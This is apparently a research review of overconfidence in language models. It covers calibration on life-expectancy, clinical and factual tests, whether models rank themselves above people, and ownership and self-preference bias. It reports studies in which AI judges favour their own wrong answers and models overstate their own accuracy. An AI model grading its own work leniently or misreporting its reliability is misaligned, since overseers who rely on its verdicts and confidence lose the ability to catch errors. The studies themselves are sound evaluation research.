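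When the models' guesses had to be within one year of the right answer, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but their true chance of success was 9.6%. When the guesses had to be within 20 years, they were 80.5% confident and their true chance was 92.0%. They were therefore overconfident by about 25 points in the first case and underconfident by about 12 in the second. Poor guesses explain little of this, since the best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time on average and nearly all the models came within 4 points of that. The models' main mistake was misjudging how much the allowed distance affected their chances.

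Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a mean expected calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 points for chat models, which are built to reply more directly. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 ranked last, with overconfidence that rose by one point for every point of added difficulty, so it stated much the same confidence whether a question was nearly hopeless or nearly certain.

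Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong signs in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from OpenAI's o3. But memorization can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong signs in only one of 751 answers and still had an ECE of 0.040.

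Reasoning models did not have this advantage in every subject. On 86 logic problems from the American law school admission test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 81% confident and 42% right, and GPT-4o was 86% confident and 36% right. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Michael and colleagues class as a chat model, was 97% confident and 97% right. On easy reading questions from a college entrance test, o3 got 98% right with an average confidence of 76%. As models improve, more tests become easy for them, so their overconfidence on a given test can disappear or turn into underconfidence, even if their confidence still varies too little with difficulty.

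### People and models with the same scores

No people took LifeEval, so it can't show whether the hard-easy effect is stronger in models. But it does show that a fair comparison needs people and models who found the questions about equally hard, and both of the studies that included people contain such pairs. In Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time and people 66%, but GPT-4o was overconfident by 26 points and people by 4. In the other study, ChatGPT and people recognised almost the same number of sketches, 12.5 and 12.4. They overestimated their scores equally before the game, but ChatGPT's error afterwards was seven times as large. On questions about university life, ChatGPT scored 16.3 and people 15.5, and ChatGPT's error afterwards was five times as large. Because the scores in each pair were so close, the hard-easy effect doesn't explain these gaps in overconfidence.

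The effect explains part of Gemini's failure with the sketches, since Gemini could hardly do the task, but it doesn't explain why Gemini's estimate rose after the game.

People's average overconfidence is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel across people, whereas repeated runs of one model tend to err in the same direction. Cash and colleagues therefore also measured the size of each respondent's error regardless of its direction. After the trivia quiz, people's estimates were wrong by an average of 3.7 questions, ChatGPT's by 3.4 and Claude Sonnet's by 1.4. When direction was counted, people's estimates averaged 1.8 questions too low and ChatGPT's 3.4 too high. On average, a randomly chosen participant's estimate would have been about as inaccurate as ChatGPT's and less accurate than Sonnet's.

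GPT-4o and some of its contemporaries overestimated themselves more than equally accurate people did, but Claude Sonnet did not, so the comparison doesn't show that models in general are more overconfident than people. The people were online volunteers answering questions outside any field of expertise, so the results may not apply to professionals. The results also may not apply to current models, since the newest model in either study was Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025.

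### Clinical questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from medical licensing exams in five specialties. Each question appeared in three wordings, for a total of 1,965. For each one, the models divided 100% confidence among four possible answers.

The weaker models tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, was right 46% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%. A hospital that chose the model with the higher stated confidence would often have chosen the less accurate one.

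GPT-4o was underconfident by 11 points on the clinical questions and overconfident by 26 on Sun and colleagues' questions, though its accuracy on the two sets differed by only 6 points. That difference in difficulty seems too small to explain the reversal. The format may have contributed, because the clinical questions required the model to divide its confidence among four options and so consider the alternatives, while Sun and colleagues asked it to defend a single answer before rating its confidence.

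For a doctor, the larger problem is that the models' confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Across the 12 models, confidence averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o had one of the widest gaps, at 64.4% and 59.0%. Correcting the models' average confidence would not solve this. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports a similar pattern on 237 nursing questions. GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Neither study measured doctors' or nurses' confidence, so neither shows whether professionals would have done better.

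### Newer models

Models released around the end of 2025 still gave ranges that were much too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate population statistics such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. For each estimate, the models also gave a range that should have had a 95% chance of containing the true figure. The ranges contained it between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true figure 43% of the time, compared with 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

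Letting a model reason for longer made its ranges wider but did not reliably make them more accurate. This qualifies the LifeEval result, which compared reasoning models with different models rather than with the same models reasoning less. A statistical correction worked better. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of the questions to estimate how much each model's ranges needed widening, then widened its ranges on the rest by the same factor. This brought most models close to 95%, so their errors were regular enough to correct without changing the models. People also give ranges that are too narrow, but Hobor and colleagues did not test people on these questions.

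For the leading models of autumn 2026, there are figures on how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent firm, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and lets the model decline to answer. The firm defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

When GPT-6.2 Astra could not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time, Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50%, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, which Artificial Analysis published in October. Both figures are for maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon 4%.

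A high guessing rate doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, because the test doesn't record how sure the model was. A model that is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions and gets 60 right is perfectly calibrated. But if it answers every question, all 40 of its failures are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 100%. Answering would also be the sensible choice on this test. The overall score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise declining, so the model would score 20 by answering everything and 0 by declining everything.

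A low rate can be just as misleading. On the version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in use in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve that by declining almost everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. Like how often an agent escalates, the rate depends on the model's threshold for answering as well as its confidence. To separate the two, Artificial Analysis would have to ask each model for its best answer and its confidence on every question, including those it would otherwise decline. Giving the same questions to people would then show whether the leading models still overestimate themselves more than people do.

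## Do models rank themselves above people?

A model can overestimate its own accuracy and still expect people to do better. It overplaces itself only if it rates itself too high relative to others, which also depends on what it expects of them. Researchers have inferred those expectations from predicted test scores, guesses in a number game, trust ratings and bets. Models from 2024 and 2025 tended to expect more of AI than of ordinary people. When asked directly, models from 2024 expected less of AI than of experts. It is harder to establish whether those expectations were wrong.

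### Estimates for experts and laypeople

Xu and colleagues gave three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high school to doctoral level. Each model estimated how many of the ten it could answer correctly. In other prompts, the models made the same estimate for someone called A, described as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models also answered the questions in separate prompts, both as themselves and while playing each of these roles.

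The models rated themselves very differently when asked for the estimate without the answers. On 100 factual questions, GPT-4o was 87% confident and got 31% right when it gave its confidence with each answer. When it only estimated its score, it predicted 25% and got 36%. If it had predicted 50% for the average person, it would have ranked itself far above that person with the first method and far below with the second.

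For each role, Xu and colleagues calculated a score that they call overplacement:

Xu and colleagues' score = (others' expected score − others' actual score) − (own expected score − own actual score)

Moore and Healy subtract in the opposite order from Xu and colleagues, so their scores have opposite signs. Suppose a model expects to get 7 questions right and gets 6. It expects an expert to get 9, but when it plays the expert it gets 6 again. Xu and colleagues' formula gives (9 − 6) − (7 − 6) = +2, and Moore and Healy's gives (7 − 9) − (6 − 6) = −2. "Overplacement" towards experts in Xu and colleagues' results therefore means that the model placed itself too low relative to experts.

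Under Moore and Healy's sign convention, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet all underplaced themselves relative to experts and overplaced themselves relative to laymen. GPT-4o and Llama 3 also overplaced themselves relative to a randomly chosen person, while Claude 3 Sonnet's estimates were fairly balanced.

However, no experts or laymen took the test. The "others' actual score" is the score of the same model playing a role, and the role hardly changed that score. The actual scores in the formula therefore almost cancel, leaving the difference between two estimates. A model that gives experts a higher estimate than itself will appear to underplace itself, however well experts really do. In Moore and Healy's experiment, by contrast, the randomly chosen person was an earlier participant with a real score.

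Here is how much that could matter for the model that expects 7 and gets 6, with made-up scores for real people:

| | Model's estimate | Model's score in the role | Overplacement from role-play | Real people's score | Overplacement from real scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 9 | 6 | −2 | 9 | +1 |
| Layman | 4 | 6 | +3 | 4 | +1 |

In this example, the model estimates the scores of both experts and laymen correctly but overestimates its own by 1, so it overplaces itself by 1 relative to both groups. The role-play method makes it appear to underplace itself relative to experts and greatly overplace itself relative to laymen.

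The experiment does show that the models ranked experts above themselves and laymen below. They may have based this ranking on the words "expert" and "layman" rather than on any assessment of the questions. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues told the models to take on a race, gender and age, and then estimate how many questions they could answer. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet gave lower estimates in female roles than in male ones, and lower estimates in roles aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than in roles between those ages, but their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less.

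The belief that experts know more than laymen is usually correct, unlike the estimates based on gender. But a model that relied on this belief would rank experts above itself even on questions where it does better. This is a bigger problem for newer models, which can outperform experts on more questions.

### Guessing what others will guess

Researchers can use a game to learn what a model expects of people without asking it to rate anyone. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models on a game in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins.

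The best guess depends on how many steps of reasoning the other players will take. If they pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is two thirds of that, or 33. If the others all reason this far and guess 33, the best guess is 22. If they take one more step and guess 22, it is 15. Each further step lowers the guess by a third, toward 0. Everyone guessing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own number.

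A player who guesses 0 against people will usually lose, though, because most people stop after a step or two of reasoning. In a large group, the best guess is two thirds of the average the player expects, so a sensible player's guess can be multiplied by 1.5 to find that average. For example, a player who guesses 20 expects an average of 30.

Kim used three prompts that differed only in the opponents, who were humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". The opponents were imaginary. Each model explained its reasoning and then gave its guess, 50 times for each prompt, for a total of 4,200 trials. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the median guesses of six of them:

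| Model | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19 | 8.25 | 3.25 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Twenty-one of the 28 models, including nearly all the newer and larger ones, guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. This group's median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Twelve of the 21 had a median of 0 against AIs, while the other nine lowered their guesses but kept medians above 0. The remaining seven models were mostly small or old. Some of them gave the same guess against every opponent, and GPT-4.1 nano typically guessed 0 even against people.

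Kim concludes that the 21 models consider themselves the most rational, followed by other AIs and then humans, and treats this as a form of self-awareness. The guesses show that the models expect AIs to take more steps of reasoning than people, but not that they underrate people. Kim puts typical human guesses at about 22 to 33. If the average falls in that range, the winning number, which is two-thirds of the average, is between 15 and 22. If people average 30, the best guess is 20. A model could therefore guess about 20 by accurately predicting how people play, even if it rated human reasoning highly.

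The models' expectations of other AIs were less accurate. If all 28 models had played each other, each using its median guess against "other AI models", the average would have been 7.8 and the winning number 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with its guess of 5, and the thirteen models that guessed 0, including GPT-4.1 nano, would have lost by guessing too low. However, 0 would have been the right guess if those thirteen had played only each other, and the prompt didn't specify which AIs were playing.

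The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is weak. The median guess was on average only 1.15 points lower against "AI models like you" than against "other AI models", while it was 15.6 points lower against other AIs than against humans. The median did not fall in 13 of the 21 models, but in 12 of these it was already 0 and couldn't go lower, so the medians may understate the difference. Average guesses are more sensitive than medians, and they were lower against "AI models like you" in 20 of the 21 models. GPT-4.1, for example, guessed 5.1 on average against other AIs and 0.9 against AIs like itself.

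Even a clear difference would not necessarily mean that a model considers itself more rational than people. A model that believes its opponents are like it can expect them to choose the same number it does. Whenever everyone chooses the same number above 0, a player can win by going lower, so this reasoning also leads to 0. It doesn't require the model to believe that its opponents are especially clever.

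A model may not have a separate picture of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine behavioural tests. A model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its behaviour just as accurately as its predictions about itself, and other models' answers about themselves were at least as useful for predicting it. Asking about the model itself consistently made the answers more flattering. The small drop in Kim's game could have a similar cause, if "like you" makes a model think of a slightly better version of AI in general.

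People also expect AI opponents to be rational, as *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found with a version of the same game. A model's high opinion of itself can't explain an expectation that people share. Models may have learned it from what people write about computers and logic.

The same study notes that the number of players matters. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so a guess of 0 can't lose. Kim's prompt mentions "all participants" but doesn't give their number, so models that assumed different group sizes could reasonably have made different guesses. Kim also tested only one wording for each kind of opponent and acknowledges that another wording might change the pattern.

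### Trust ratings and bets

In the guessing game, a low guess can reflect either a high opinion of AI or a view about how AIs will coordinate. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked about trust more directly in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, adapting two studies of people. They asked models how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm, then had them bet on one or the other.

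*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. Making a task seem more objective increased people's trust in and use of algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), some participants saw an algorithm make forecasts, and all participants then chose whether to tie their reward to the future forecasts of the algorithm or of a person. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. People lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

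In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. They also point out that other researchers have miscited an influential paper, which studied the effect of seeing an algorithm err, as a study of how often people use algorithms. A model that learned from human writing could therefore have picked up either a preference for algorithmic judgment or a distrust of it.

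Bo and colleagues first tested eight models in mid-2024, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families: GPT, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3. For each of 27 tasks, the models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100. The expert suited the task, such as a pilot for flying a plane or a radio DJ for recommending music. Each model gave its ratings 100 times per task, and the prompts didn't say how well the expert or the algorithm performed.

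All eight models gave the human experts higher trust ratings on average. The difference ranged from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 points for Llama 3 70B. Five models rated the expert significantly higher on every task, while people in Castelo and colleagues' study had favoured humans on 77% of tasks. The difference tended to be largest on the tasks where people also favoured experts most, especially in the larger models. The ratings may therefore partly repeat opinions in the models' training data.

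Bo and colleagues showed the models past predictions before asking them to bet. In one task, a model saw ten cases of possible heart disease, each with a cardiologist's prediction, an algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on which would get another prediction right. The cardiologist had the better record in half the trials and the algorithm in the other half, so a model that always followed the record would have bet on each equally often. Each model made 200 bets on each of six tasks.

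A record of ten cases is short, but it is strong evidence. If every level of accuracy is equally likely beforehand, a predictor that got nine of the ten right has about a 97% chance of being more accurate than one that got five right. Someone would have to start out about 30 times as confident in the predictor with the worse record as in the other to prefer it.

The models bet on the algorithm more often in all six tasks. They chose it about 70% of the time when predicting students' performance and whether offenders would reoffend. On heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the cardiologist in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest. Bo and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the bets. The table below uses its coefficients to estimate each language model's chance of choosing the predictor with the better record on a typical task, and includes newer models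 tested in January 2026.

| Models | When the human's record was better | When the algorithm's record was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | more than 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 usually bet against the human, even when the human had been right nine times out of ten and the algorithm only five. They could interpret the track records to some extent, since they usually chose correctly when the algorithm was better. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms, the models overall had no consistent preference between them, so the human and algorithm labels probably caused the models to bet against the human.

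Of the 48 combinations of model and task, 35 showed a significant bias towards the algorithm and three towards the human. Llama 3.1 8B bet more or less at random, and GPT-4 Turbo, which accounted for nearly all the refusals to choose, did not consistently favour the algorithm.

The two experiments differed in more than the type of answer, so their results don't show that the models claimed to trust people but really trusted machines. The models gave ratings for tasks in general without seeing any record of performance, but they bet on specific predictions after seeing one. The example prompt for the bets also begins, "We've built an algorithm", which might suggest that the person asking hopes the algorithm will do well. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they followed the designs of the human studies and did not make the two prompts directly comparable. A better test of the inconsistency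 would be to show the models the same record before asking for both a rating and a bet.

### What changed in newer models

In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. The average difference between trust in experts and trust in algorithms had almost disappeared. Only GPT-5 showed a significant average difference, in favour of the algorithm. But all six models rated the algorithm higher than the expert more often than the reverse.

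A model can rate the algorithm above the expert on most tasks even if its average ratings for the two are equal. Suppose it rates the algorithm 5 points higher on 18 of the 27 tasks and the expert 10 points higher on the other nine. The algorithm gets the higher rating twice as often, but the average difference is zero. The newer models still tended to prefer human experts on subjective tasks.

The newer models were also much better at betting on the predictor with the better record. Their remaining bias towards the algorithm fell just short of statistical significance, though scores above 90% left little room for it to show. Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favourable views of AI in recent training data may explain the changes. Better reasoning would help a model recognise when a person is more accurate, while more favourable views would raise its trust in algorithms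 whether or not the algorithms are accurate.

### An algorithm is not the model itself

These ratings and bets can't show directly whether a model ranks itself above people, because the models were comparing people with an algorithm, not with themselves. An algorithm could be a simple formula for predicting exam results, and a model might trust such a formula more than itself. In the 2024 ratings, Bo and colleagues also replaced "an algorithm" with "an LLM agent", which describes the model much more closely. The models rated the agent lower than the algorithm, and their preference for human experts grew. The preference shrank when the prompt described an "expert algorithm" instead.

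So a model's trust in algorithms may overstate its trust in itself. Bo and colleagues' design could test this with a small change. The model would first predict the outcomes of ten cases, then see its results beside the cardiologist's and bet on itself or the cardiologist. Other trials would attribute the model's results to another AI, to separate a preference for itself from a preference for AI in general. The cardiologist should do better than the model on some cases and worse on others.

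### How far the evidence agrees

In both the predicted scores and the trust ratings, models of 2024 rated experts above AI. Xu and colleagues' models ranked experts above themselves, and Bo and colleagues' models trusted experts more than algorithms or LLM agents. The guessing game is consistent with this, because its human opponents were ordinary players. Game theorists tend to guess closer to 0 than most people do, so a model that accounted for this should guess lower against them. The game results are closer to the estimates for laymen, since in both cases models expected more of AI than of people with no special skill.

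The bets are the exception, because the smaller models of 2024 favoured algorithms even over experts with a better record. They are also the clearest evidence of a mistake, since a model that bets on the worse predictor has ignored good evidence. A model may well be right to expect people to average 30 in the guessing game, or laymen to do worse than itself on doctoral-level physics. This mistake had become rare by January 2026, so it is weak evidence of how newer models choose between a person and an algorithm when the track records are clear.

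None of the three experiments measured overplacement, because none compared a model's expectations with the scores of real people on the same questions. A model that ranks itself above people is wrong only if it exaggerates its lead, and it can also be wrong to rank itself below them. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 research problems in *TheoPhysEval*. If it expected most physicists to do better on problems like those, it would probably be underplacing itself.

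*Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, a study by Don Moore listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform, includes the missing comparison. People and language models guess how others answered survey questions, as on the American television show *Family Feud*. They then estimate their own and others' performance, and Moore uses the estimates to measure overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. Researchers could submit forecasts of the outcome until 30 November 2026, and no results had appeared by early December.

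The task suits the purpose because the survey supplies the right answers, so no expert has to decide who is correct. Any individual can also still be wrong about what most people said. The study separates the three kinds of overconfidence, whereas an earlier comparison, *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026), covers only overprecision.

The results will be most informative if Moore reports easy and hard questions separately, and if the models estimate both people's scores and other models' scores. Under Moore and Healy's theory, people should rank themselves too low on hard questions, but models should rank themselves too high on them if they know less about their own performance than about people's.

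## Do models favour an answer because it is their own?

A model may favour its own answer over a person's simply because the answer is its own, even if it doesn't generally rate itself above people. Researchers have looked for this in two settings. In one, a model gives its confidence in an answer that is presented as either its own or a user's. In the other, the model judges its own answer against someone else's, usually without knowing who wrote which.

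### The same answer in another turn

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked chat models how likely an answer was to be right. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, where a model's own answers normally appear, or in the user's turn. They tested six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. All six were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn, an effect called ownership bias.

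The size of the bias depended on how the researchers measured confidence. Average confidence was 15.8 points higher in the assistant's turn when the researchers asked whether the answer was correct and read off the probability of "true". The difference was 18.1 points when the models stated a percentage, and 26.8 points when they chose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers. GPT-5.2 had the same bias, with differences of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

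In this experiment, a model's "own" answer is any answer that appears in the assistant's turn. Each of the four options appeared there at some point, so the model would not have chosen most of them. The bias therefore can't depend on the model having worked out the answer or recognising its own style. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. People show a similar choice-supportive bias when they think better of an option after choosing it. The wording may also have contributed, because the models rated "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

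The user's message contained a question and an answer, and nothing indicated that a person had worked the answer out or even believed it. The lower confidence therefore doesn't show that models rate human judgment below their own.

The proposed remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence. On MMLU this lowered the expected calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on the method. Part of that gain comes from the experiment's design, in which only one option in four is right, so a calibrated model's confidence would average 25%. The averages were roughly 50% to 79% with the answer in the assistant's turn and 34% to 61% with it in the user's, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The gains on mathematical word problems were smaller, at 8 to 14 points.

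The remedy may help less when an agent has to find its own mistakes, because models were often about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. But it takes almost no effort to try, and an agent reviewing its own work normally sees it in the assistant's turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also looked for the cause of the miscalibration. They compared each base model, which has had only the initial training, with its post-trained version, used both with and without the chat format. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to each option. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but raised the calibration error by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points of error. Post-training is therefore the main cause of the poor calibration, and the chat format is a smaller one. The comparison can't show whether post-training also causes ownership bias,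 because the researchers did not swap the turns in the base models.

### When a model judges its own answer

Developers often use models to grade or compare answers because human graders are slow and expensive. If one of the answers comes from the judge itself, the judge may score it above what an independent standard supports, which is called self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measure it as a difference between two win rates:

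self-preference = win rate the judge gives itself − its win rate under the independent standard

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) had models answer questions about long texts and then judge pairs of answers in which only one was right. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of comparisons, but its answer was right in 66%, so its self-preference was 7 percentage points.

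A judge can also prefer its own answers more than half the time and still underrate them. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while the combined verdict of three other models gave it 54.5%, so its self-preference was −2.2 points. That verdict was a less reliable standard than an answer key. It agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample of 100 comparisons.

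A good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated warranted from unwarranted preference by using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. In pairs of maths solutions where only one was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it preferred its own. But when its own solution was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

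Both figures can be true of the same model because a strong model is rarely wrong. Here are two made-up judges, each comparing its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions:

| | Own answer is better | Chooses itself when better | Chooses itself when worse | Win rate it gives itself | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge | 70 of 100 | 67 of 70 | 18 of 30 | 85% | +15 points |
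| Stronger judge | 90 of 100 | 89 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 97% | +7 points |

Stronger judges show less self-preference overall, but they are more likely to choose their own answer when it is wrong. This would explain two findings that seem to conflict. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that self-preference fell from 41.7 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 in the 14-billion-parameter model. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to choose their own wrong answers more often. The second finding matters more to someone relying on a judge to catch its own mistakes.

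### Wrong answers by other models

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it couldn't solve the problem and would find that answer convincing whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, then having the judge compare it with the same better answer. If the judge favours its own wrong answer more than the replacement, only the difference counts as self-preference.

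On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions an average 54% chance of being better, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong solutions. That estimate comes from only 20 of the model's errors. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong solutions a 33% chance, nearly 5 points less than it gave other models' wrong solutions. Without that comparison, a researcher would have mistaken the 33% for self-preference.

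Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way exceeded this control. About half of the earlier results that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in some of the larger models. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points.

The remaining preference could exist only because a judge agrees with its own answer. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues limited the replacements to answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were similar but less precise, so agreement about the final answer probably doesn't explain all of the preference.

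It is also unclear whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Using the control, Roytburg and colleagues found that the effect varied between models and that reasoning increased self-preference in some Qwen models.

### Familiar style, recognition and agreement

One early explanation is that models favour familiar text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight older models' judgments with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer.

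Wataoka and colleagues looked for a cause using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Four of the six open models they examined favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the models had written them. If this explanation is right, a model favours its own writing only because it is familiar. But the researchers couldn't test this on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

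Changing the style of answers reduces self-preference. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same attractive style, the self-preference of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70B version fell from 3.3 to 1.4. The bias is therefore present before post-training. It was no worse afterwards, whereas calibration error did get worse after post-training in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment.

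A judge might also recognise its own writing. Mahbub and Feng asked models in separate prompts which of two answers they had written. When a judge's own answer was wrong, the judge tended to prefer the answer it claimed as its own, with a correlation of 0.63. This correlation alone doesn't show that recognition causes the preference, because a model may claim whichever answer it thinks is right.

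Mahbub and Feng replaced just two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. This made judges worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer them when they were wrong. Mistral Small, for instance, chose correctly in 34% of the cases where its own answer was wrong, up from 27%. The synonyms had not noticeably damaged the answers, since human raters saw no difference in quality and the same changes to other models' answers affected the judges much less.

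When the judge paraphrased its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, its self-recognition and its preference for its own wrong answers both increased. If style were the whole cause of the bias, this should have reduced it further. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the styles match, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with. Rewriting cannot remove that preference without changing what the answer says.

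In another test, the researchers swapped the explanations, attaching the judge's to its rival's correct option and the rival's to the judge's wrong one. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option, even though they had originally rejected it. So style and agreement both affect the verdict, and a familiar explanation can outweigh the judge's own earlier answer.

### Judges that mark themselves down

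Not all models favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 judges on pairs of answers that were about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

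Eight of the judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs. When both answers came from other models, it chose a designated answer 43% of the time, so its bias towards itself was 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a bias of 23 points against itself. Llama 3.2 3B was one of the three with no significant bias, but it almost never picked the same answer when the order of the pair was reversed, so its score of zero doesn't show that it judged fairly.

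The baseline is an average over other models' answers, so it doesn't account for judges liking one model's style more than another's. If LongCat writes in a style that most judges like, it will choose its own answers more often than the baseline even without favouring itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may likewise have written in a style that most judges, including itself, like less. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare how different judges rate the same answer.

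Clear criteria don't fully remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as judges of whether answers met specific criteria. A program could check some of these, such as whether a text contained no commas. On those criteria, only two of the 12 judges were clearly more likely to wrongly pass their own failed answers than those of unrelated models.

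The bias was larger on programming tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as that of unrelated models, partly because its own failures were harder to spot. Among programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and in the fourth, the easiest, GPT-5 made no such errors about its own code. The ratio also exaggerates the practical effect, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly and so rarely passed anyone's failed code.

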